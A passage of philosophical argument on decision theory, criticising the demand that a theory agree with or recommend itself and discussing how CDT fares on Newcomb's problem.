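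The demand for agreement looks more neutral, because it uses each theory's own standard. Pettigrew applied it to rivals of expected utility theory, and Soares and Fallenstein apply it to CDT, which fails. But agreement is too easy to achieve. Even a useless theory, such as one that requires agents to always take the alphabetically first option and never replace the theory, agrees with itself.

It is also unreasonable to require a theory to recommend itself in every environment, because no theory that gives any weight to consequences can do so. If a powerful being will ruin any machine that still follows such a theory tomorrow, the theory will recommend its own replacement today. The requirement is therefore reasonable only if one first excludes environments that punish a theory as such. Critics of CDT would keep Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to how many boxes the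 agent will take, while defenders would exclude it, because the predictor fills the boxes before the agent can do anything about them.
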